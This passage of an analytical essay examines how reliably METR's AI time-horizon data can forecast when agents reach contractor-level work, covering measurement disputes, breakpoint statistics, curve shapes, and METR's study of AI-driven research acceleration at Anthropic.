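TH1.1 contains no information about the relationship beyond 30 hours, and the work-month threshold is more than five times as long. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become flat or steep again in that range. The horizon would then rise sharply on a flat stretch or stall on a steep one, even if the underlying ability kept improving at the same rate. Because most human times in METR's November 2026 suite are estimates, it will be hard to tell whether a bend in that range comes from the tasks or from the estimates.

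In the same analysis, Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' ability scores instead of their horizons. The rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of steadily rising ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Contractor work requires a success rate above 50%, so some forecasters prefer the 80% horizon. But Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% figures are roughly ten times too high.

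His argument starts from the fact that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty at a given length. If half the tasks of that length are easier, with a 97% chance of success, and half are harder by the same amount on the logistic scale, with a 35% chance, the model's average success rate is 66%. The harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it, so tasks have to be much shorter for the average to reach 80%. At 50% the two effects cancel, so the 50% horizon doesn't change.

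Moss distinguished the "typical" horizon, for a typical task, from the "marginal" horizon, for a random task of a given length. He said that METR reports something close to the typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than one minute.

Thomas Kwa and Alexander Barry, who both work on METR's analysis, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report but said that METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. Barry's own model of the marginal horizon gave 80% horizons for recent leading AI models that were about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long.

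He said the gap arose because Moss had included tasks with estimated human times when measuring how much difficulty varies. If a researcher guesses eight hours for a two-hour task, the task looks surprisingly easy for its length, and Moss's model counts the researcher's error as variation in difficulty. Moss withdrew his claim that METR reports the typical horizon, but maintained that its figure isn't clearly the marginal one either. He also accepted that a proper answer requires modelling the human times, and that with the public data the result would depend mostly on the model's assumptions.

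Barry's objection makes a tenfold overstatement look unlikely, but the published values are still imprecise, and anyone who extrapolates them should allow for an error of at least a factor of two. This affects the dates less than the dispute might suggest. In Moss's model of steady exponential growth, agents reach the work-month at 80% reliability in February 2029 on the typical definition and in October 2030 on the marginal one.

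### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

If all the human times are too long by the same factor k, the true crossing comes D × log₂ k later, where D is the doubling time, just as if the threshold were k times higher. METR used this argument in 2025 when it said that a tenfold error in its measurements would change the arrival date by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error moves the date by only one year.

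Many of the complaints about METR's human times concern errors that would shift the whole line without changing its slope. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all slow by a similar factor, the error would be of this kind. So would much of what ErnestScribbler found in November 2026. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%.

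Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. Suppose the overstatement grew steadily from zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the five 2025 models, to a factor of two for Claude Opus 4.5, the last. That would add one false doubling in 273 days, or 0.00366 doublings a day. Subtracting that from the fitted slope of 0.00848 leaves 0.00482, so the doubling time rises from 3.9 months to 6.8, and the central date for the work-month moves from June 2027 to March 2029. A factor of two that applied equally to all five models would delay that date by only four months.

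The same error has little effect on a long series. Over the almost seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, one false doubling would change a doubling time of 196 days to about 213. Kwa used this reasoning in a January 2026 note for METR, writing that the tasks cover such a wide range of lengths that even an error correlated with length would hardly affect the long-run doubling time. But he included a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longer tasks lack measured human completion times, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

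Some errors do seem to grow this way. Barry's noise correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about 0.65 doublings, but he found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The change of task suite also made the trend line steeper, lowering the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raising that of GPT-5 by 55%.

It is unclear whether the remaining error makes growth look too fast or too slow. Noise and flat curves make the newest horizons too long, which overstates growth. But if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which understates it. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that could change the doubling time and can't be tested with the public data, and has asked METR for the data to check it.

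## Can one year of data show that progress has sped up?

A speed-up is a difference between two growth rates, and one year of data gives only the later rate. The earlier rate has to come from older models, which METR tested on partly different tasks. The table shows METR's doubling times by period and task suite, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 | TH2 (November 2026) |
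|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days | |
| Latest estimate | | | About 110 days (3.6 months) |

Each column shows the effect of the period, and each row shows the effect of the tasks. On TH1, starting the line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109. For models since 2024, switching to TH1.1 cuts it by another 20 days. The top row shows no such drop, but METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so have a slightly different trend.

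The new tasks matter more for the claim of a speed-up than 20 days would suggest. They lowered the horizon of GPT-4, the model at which the old pace gives way to the new one, and this makes earlier growth look slower and later growth look faster. In a rough calculation from just three models (GPT-2, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5), the TH1 horizons give a doubling time of about 203 days before GPT-4 and 172 after it, so growth speeds up by roughly a fifth. With the TH1.1 horizons for the two later models, the doubling times are 222 and 151 days, and growth speeds up by almost half.

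METR's intervals aren't enough to tell whether the pace changed, because they leave out the scatter of models around the trend line. The TH1 and TH1.1 figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction, which would lengthen the shorter doubling times somewhat.

The November figure of 110 days is longer than the 89 days on TH1.1, but this isn't good evidence that progress slowed in 2026, because METR changed the tasks as well as adding models.

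### How a forecaster fits a break

A breakpoint is a date at which the forecaster takes the growth rate to change. The usual model consists of two straight lines that meet at that date, τ:

y = a + b × x + c × max(0, x − τ)

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it, so a speed-up means c is above zero. If the forecaster fixed τ in advance, ordinary least squares gives c and its standard error, with n − 3 degrees of freedom because the model has three parameters. If τ is unknown, the forecaster repeats the fit for each candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

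One year of data is far too little to show that progress has sped up. In the series of five 2025 models, a break at GPT-5's release in August gives a doubling time of 98 days before it and 179 days after it. That would look like a marked slowdown on a chart, but the change in slope, c, is only 0.8 standard errors from zero. With two degrees of freedom, it would have to be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Breaks at the releases of o3 and Claude Opus 4 are also far from significant. For a break at GPT-5 to be significant, the slope would have to change by 0.026 doublings a day, three times the average slope for the year. A speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time from four months to about one.

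Older data help by giving better estimates of the earlier growth rate and the scatter. Suppose a long series had established both exactly, with a doubling time of 196 days and the same scatter as the 2025 models (0.31 doublings). The 2025 slope would then be 2.3 standard errors above the old one, enough to pass an ordinary significance test. If the growth rate had never changed, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 50.

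### Choosing the date after seeing the data

The one-in-50 figure is right only if the forecaster chose the start of 2025 before looking at the results. People tend to put the break where the chart seems to bend. Random scatter makes some stretch of almost any series look steeper than the rest, and people who search across dates for a break will find that stretch.

Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests of neighbouring break dates share most of their data points, so searching over ten dates gives a false-alarm rate below 40%, but still well above 5%. A forecaster who fits a line "since 2024" because the line gets steep there has done the same search by eye.

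One remedy is to include the search for a break date in the test. The analyst simulates thousands of series that follow a straight line with realistic scatter, finds the best break in each and records its size in standard errors. A break in the real data is significant only if it is larger, by this measure, than 95% of the simulated ones. The Bonferroni correction is cruder and multiplies the probability by the number of dates considered. If the forecaster would have accepted any of eight dates, the one-in-50 probability rises to about 0.15, or roughly one in seven, and the result is no longer significant.

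Another remedy is a penalty for extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores each model as

BIC = n × ln(sum of squared gaps / n) + k × ln n

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and the lowest score wins. A break adds two parameters, the change in slope and the date. With the 11 record-setting models in METR's TH1.1 comparison, a break has to reduce the sum of squared gaps by at least 35% to improve the score. With five models it has to reduce it by 47%. The best break in the 2025 series manages 36%, so BIC prefers the straight line, although BIC relies on a large-sample approximation and is only a rough guide for five points.

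The cleanest check is to test a published break date and growth rate on models released afterwards. Those models can't have influenced the choice of date or rate, so an ordinary statistical test on them is valid. But this requires waiting, because a few months of new releases, like the data behind the original slope, cover too short a span to estimate growth precisely.

### Epoch AI's test on four measures

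Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they predict the results of models not used to fit them. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1; an index built from several maths benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

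The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from one straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in values between record-setting models so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

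Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line since 2023. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

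Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the change in ECI growth.

The evidence that progress sped up somewhat in 2024 is fairly strong, because there are about two years of data on each side of the change and it appears in several measures. The size of the speedup is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 40% to a factor of three depending on the measure and the model. Since four years of data leave this much uncertainty, a growth rate estimated from one year deserves even less confidence.

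Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these areas, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. That could include part of a contractor's job, since computers can partly check the code but not whether the client will approve the finished work.

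### When a jump looks like a steeper line

Epoch AI's best-fitting model has both a jump and a steeper slope, and the two are easy to confuse in a short series. Suppose the doubling time stays at 196 days, but halfway through the year a new training method gives every later model a one-off gain of one doubling. If releases are spread evenly over the year, a straight line fitted to them will show a doubling time of roughly 110 days. The forecaster would report growth almost 80% faster than before, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump.

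This problem arose in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview got an unusually high capability score. The post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its trend implied, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos costs about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times larger. He considered larger size one of the two most plausible explanations, ahead of a research speed-up caused by AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the first post noted that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend line.

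### METR's study of Anthropic

More data were available by November. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, training data and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. The main evidence it could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The central result, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

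Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the interval from the index because it also covers problems that the regression leaves out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index uses easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

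The result depends heavily on a few recent models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate without them, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. thezvi writes that with only the public models, one could still argue for a one-time step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the internal models rule this out. Testing a claimed break requires later data like these, but the internal models are also at the end of the series, where each point has the most influence on the slope.

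METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still showed progress speeding up by a factor of about two, according to Rodriguez, who summarised the study in a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The strongest objection she had seen was from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for this, he found a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

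Ord's figure is below the 95% interval but within METR's wider range. A single defensible choice about how to treat one model was therefore enough to move the estimate outside the interval. If METR's calculation treated October 2025 as a known break date, the interval also omits the uncertainty about when the change began.

The same imprecision affects a threshold Anthropic set for itself, at which AI would speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the August report understated the acceleration. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true value is above or below two. Anthropic has since said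 in its filing for a stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

Converting the result into time horizons adds uncertainty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If AECI followed the same rule, growth 1.9 times as fast would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to 69. METR's latest estimate is 110 days, which shows no such change, although it covers other companies' models and uses different tasks. The conversion also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the index as lower down, which Lewis would dispute. If points near the top of AECI represent less progress, the line would steepen even if progress had not sped up.

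### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from that use of AI, then without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

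The published evidence for the 80% is thin. The speed-up started around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. That timing fits the explanation, but it would also fit anything else that changed that autumn. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

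Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map, and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within its team. Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust, although they can compare the 1.9 with Ord's 1.4.

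The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. According to the summary of their analysis in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and the share due to AI remains open. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But METR considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that they might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

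The same post argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can speed up for a while without the best models in the field improving any faster. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. It says this could be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli ended up convinced by it.

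These explanations lead to different crossing dates. Gains from catching up end once a company draws level, and spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely, but gains from AI assistance could persist or grow as the models improve. Yet all of these explanations would produce much the same steeper line over the 12 months that METR studied.

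## Can the data tell steady exponential growth from a curve that bends?

Growth can also speed up or slow down gradually instead of at a breakpoint, so that the points curve on the log scale. One year of data can't distinguish a straight line from a curve that levels off at 40 hours or one that shoots up to infinity, and even the record since 2019 rules out only a few shapes. The choice of shape rests mostly on arguments from outside the data, and it can move a crossing date by years.

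### Five candidate shapes

The table gives the logarithm of the horizon H at time t for each shape, along with the doubling time. The other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates.

| Shape | log₂ H(t) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b × t | 1/b, always the same |
| Quadratic | a + b × t + c × t² | 1/(b + 2c × t) |
| Power law | a + b × t^c | t^(1 − c)/(b × c) |
| S-curve | log₂ K − log₂(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | (0.693/r) × (1 + e^(r(t − m))) |
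| Hyperbola | log₂ A − q × log₂(t* − t) | 0.693 × (t* − t)/q |

The straight line represents ordinary exponential growth. A quadratic with c above zero bends upward. In the power law, t is the time since a chosen starting date, and growth is superexponential if c is above one and subexponential if it is below one.

The S-curve begins as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. At its turning point, on date m, the horizon is half the ceiling and the doubling time is twice what it was at the start. The hyperbola's doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before t*, the date when the horizon becomes infinite.

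### Why one year of each looks the same

Over a short stretch, any smooth curve stays close to a straight line, and the gap grows with the square of the distance. The next table compares an exponential, an S-curve with a ceiling of 40 hours, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the end of 2027. All three pass through 138 minutes on 19 June 2025, the middle of the five-model line, and have a doubling time of 118 days on that date.

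| Curve | 24 February 2025 | 24 November 2025 | Mid-June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 69 minutes | 337 minutes | 34 hours |
| Straight line | 70 minutes | 349 minutes | 167 hours |
| Hyperbola | 73 minutes | 382 minutes | 10,600 hours |

On the release dates of the first and last of the five models, the curves differ by at most 13%, less than a typical model's 24% distance from the line. By June 2027, the highest curve is about 300 times as high as the lowest, and the S-curve never reaches a work-month.

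Adding a t² term to the regression on the five models gives a slight downward bend, but its coefficient, c, is only 0.8 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval includes curves whose growth rate rose or fell by more than four times the average rate between February and November 2025. With the same number of models and the same scatter, doubling the span of the data would cut the standard error of c to a quarter, compared with half for the slope.

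Over the longer record, which covers models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, according to METR's page of current values. But the case against the hyperbola is weaker without the oldest models. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and compared the two curves using Akaike weights, which measure the relative support for each curve after penalizing extra parameters. The exponential got 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. The post warns that these weights are sensitive to which models the analyst includes.

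### Moss's four curves

Moss tested the shapes on the individual task results instead of the finished horizons. He estimated the AIs' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together in a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior range for each unknown and updates it with the data. The core is a formula from item-response theory:

p(success) = σ( a × (θ − d) )

θ is the AI's ability, d is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and each task deviates randomly from that average. Ability is a function of release date, either a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve. The S-curve puts a ceiling on ability, and ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon.

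He compared the shapes by how well each predicts a result left out of the fit. On the TH1.1 data, the scores (expected log predictive density) differed by at most about six points, and he judged all four fit equally well. Their forecasts differ far more. The table shows his average crossing dates at 50% reliability, with 95% intervals.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
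| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The quadratic puts the one-month date ten months earlier than the straight line does, and the 125-year date 31 months earlier. Each interval assumes that its own curve has the right shape. Together the two intervals cover March 2027 to May 2029, but this range leaves out the S-curve, on which the crossing almost never happens.

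The straight-line date is a year later than September 2027, the date Malo and colleagues found with almost the same doubling time. Counting a month as 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours would add 2.1 doublings, or nine months, which would explain most of the gap. The differences between Moss's dates are therefore more informative than the dates themselves.

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. His estimate of that date stayed close to the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. The data did contain some evidence against a slowdown, because the power law's estimated exponent was above one.

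Thomas Kwa of METR replied that Moss should use the models back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit them best. Moss added the older data and found even smaller differences, about three points. But the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well, and he didn't test two straight lines with a break. He also treated the human times as exact, so he considers all his intervals too narrow.

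The score he used is a weak guide to the future because leaving out one result at a time tests whether a curve can fill gaps among models already in the data. Epoch AI tested how well curves predicted the following six months, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Several accelerating curves did about equally well on that test too.

### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, using the hours themselves instead of their logarithms. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

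That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal percentage errors count equally. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds 188 to the sum of squares, while a 100% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon adds only 16, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their curves have more parameters. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

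Later measurements have passed this S-curve's ceiling, which is twice its height at the turning point. In METR's original data, o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 137 minutes in August, so the curve was at a little under two hours at its turning point in June, and its ceiling was a little under four. TH1.1 gave GPT-5 a 55% longer horizon, which would put the ceiling at around six hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is twice that, at 12 hours, although Cotra's interval for it starts at 5.3 hours, so that model alone doesn't show that horizons have passed the ceiling. But Claude Mythos Preview followed at roughly 16 hours and GPT-6 Astra at about a work week.

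Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base language model and one for reasoning:

H = γ₁ × base(t) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(t))

For models without reasoning, the last term is zero. The estimated turning points were November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

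They also proved why such a product can look exponential. If k technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply, total growth starts at k times the rate of a single technology. The multiple falls by one each time a technology levels off, and growth ends when the last one does. A long exponential might therefore be a series of S-curves that lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

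The second model's dated forecast was also too low. METR's original line, which has a doubling time of 207 days and reaches the work-month in mid-2029, was at only about four hours in July 2026. A curve that flattened near four hours can't fit the 2026 models. Growth could still follow an S-curve, because one with a high enough ceiling will fit any series that is still rising.

### What epidemics teach about turning points

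Epidemiologists know this problem well. A simple model of an epidemic has the number of people infected so far, N, growing at the rate

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

where K is the number who will eventually catch the disease. Early on, N/K is close to zero and the growth rate is practically r whatever the value of K. The ceiling affects the curve only once N is a sizeable fraction of it.

On a log scale, an S-curve that has reached a fraction p of its ceiling is −log₂(1 − p) doublings below the exponential it started as. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is 0.15 doublings, and at 20% it is 0.32, about the same as the scatter of a typical 2025 model around the line. At 50%, the turning point, the gap is one doubling. With an initial doubling time of four months, the curve goes from 20% to the turning point in eight months. Most of the evidence for a turning point therefore arrives shortly before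 it or after it.

Castro, Ares and colleagues studied a model of Covid-19 in Spain that included lockdowns in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (2020). They found that even after new infections began to slow, the data didn't determine when the peak would come or whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce one. Forecasts were reliable for a short time, then the possible paths spread apart very quickly. The problem remained with artificial data that had no measurement errors, because exponential growth magnifies tiny differences in the estimated rates.

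In an epidemic, K can't exceed the country's population, but nobody knows of a similar limit for time horizons. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve: the exponential hasn't visibly slowed, and small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings.

### The argument from an infinite horizon

Some forecasters expect an upward bend on theoretical grounds, independent of the fit. If an AI could someday do any task a person can do, however long it takes, its success rate wouldn't fall to 50% at any task length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Kwa called this a good argument in his January 2026 note for METR.

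Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the analysis behind the AI 2027 scenario, add a reason to expect the bend before that point. For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Someone who can plan and correct mistakes over a month already has most of the skills needed for a two-month task. They caution that this may not carry over to AIs, which have so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

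*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* disputes the first step. METR's logistic curve reaches 50% at a finite task length unless its steepness β falls to zero, which would mean that longer tasks were no harder. People also do worse on longer tasks. On a curve fitted to METR's human attempts, the success rate is 22% for 16-hour tasks and would be about 3% for one-month tasks, so an AI that exactly matched these people would have a finite horizon. METR considers these rates too low because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, but success would probably still fall with length if the incentives were better.

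The post proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human participants. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. The human-relative horizon becomes infinite if the AI's success rate falls no faster with task length than the human rate does, which is much easier to achieve than an infinite 50% horizon. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the Akaike weights favoured a hyperbola over an exponential by 0.99 to 0.01. The case for an infinite horizon is therefore stronger for comparisons with people than for METR's fixed 50% mark, though the result depends on the weak human baseline.

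A second difficulty is that even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it could follow a straight line on the log scale for another ten years before bending. The argument doesn't establish when the bend comes, and a forecaster who wants a date for the work-month needs to know whether it comes before or after the horizon reaches 167 hours.

The bend might also come from how the horizon is measured. Nguyen and Fithian consider it possible that, over some range of longer tasks, difficulty stops rising with length. If it never rose again, an AI whose ability improved at a steady pace would reach an infinite horizon as soon as it passed that level of difficulty. It is also unclear what a very long horizon means. Kwa points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. He sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year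 horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback.

### How the AI 2027 model builds in the bend

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, using a central doubling time of 4.5 months, and simulates many possible futures. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave subexponential growth 10%.

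In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10 × D × (1 − 0.9^n)

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10 × D, or 45 months, so the horizon is infinite by then. The table gives the results of this formula and its counterparts for the two forecasters' central thresholds, 1.5 work-months for Jurkovic and ten work-years for Lifland. It leaves out the model's other steps, which account for AI speeding up its own research, the cost and speed of the agents, and unreleased models.

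| Each doubling compared with the last | Wait for 1.5 work-months | Wait for ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |
| The same | 45 months | 73 months |
| 10% longer | 71 months | 168 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, a threshold 80 times as high adds only eight months to the wait. The starting point matters even less. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the wait for a horizon of ten work-years would rise from 37 months to 41. The forecast date depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve and little on the measured horizon.

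*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, criticizes the model for this insensitivity. It also objects that the model's authors gave little justification for the particular curve, and that the curve doesn't match METR's earlier data when extended into the past.

The mismatch is easy to reproduce with 50% horizons. Traced back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, a curve in which each earlier doubling took longer falls to GPT-4's four minutes almost exactly at that model's release, 23 months earlier. But it reaches GPT-2's two seconds in early 2017, two years before that model's release. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months puts GPT-2's level in early 2021, about two years too late. Neither curve therefore fits the whole period, and the past data don't clearly favour either.

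The AI 2027 forecasters accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but still defended superexponential growth on conceptual grounds. Their next model, the AI Futures Model, links the horizon to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of calendar time. A parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" sets the bend. Each doubling of the horizon requires less progress than the last if the factor is below one, and more if it is above one.

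According to Kwa, changing this parameter can move the arrival of the first automated coder, an AI that could take over a company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. He adds that there is little data on what its value should be. Over the nine months covered by the five 2025 models, a factor of 0.9 would have raised the growth rate by about 0.002 doublings a day. The 95% margin on that change is 0.045, over 20 times as large. With the same number of models and the same scatter, the series would need to cover about three and a half years for the change to be detectable.

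Better evidence about whether the curve bends may come from outside the time-horizon data. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland cited METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, not a new bend in the time-horizon chart.

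## What would count as contractor level, and does the benchmark measure it?

The crossing dates so far assume that a horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks counts as contractor level. Under other defensible tests, the threshold could be anywhere from 40 hours to several thousand. Agents also do much worse on paid and in-house work than you would expect from their time horizons, although they seem to be improving at that work about as fast as on METR's tasks.

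### Tests on METR's own scale

A forecaster can define contractor level as a 50% horizon of a work-month, or as an 80% horizon of a day or a week. If 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, an 80% horizon of an eight-hour day corresponds to a 50% horizon of 40 hours. An 80% horizon of a 40-hour week corresponds to a 50% horizon of 200 hours, which is close to a work-month. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a work week, so its 80% horizon should already be close to a day.

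A client might want a success rate above 80%. In its January 2026 note, METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to an AI. Where mistakes are costly or hard to spot, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. On the usual logistic curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 98% horizon of 26 minutes, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total.

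### A contractor's hours and a maintainer's hours

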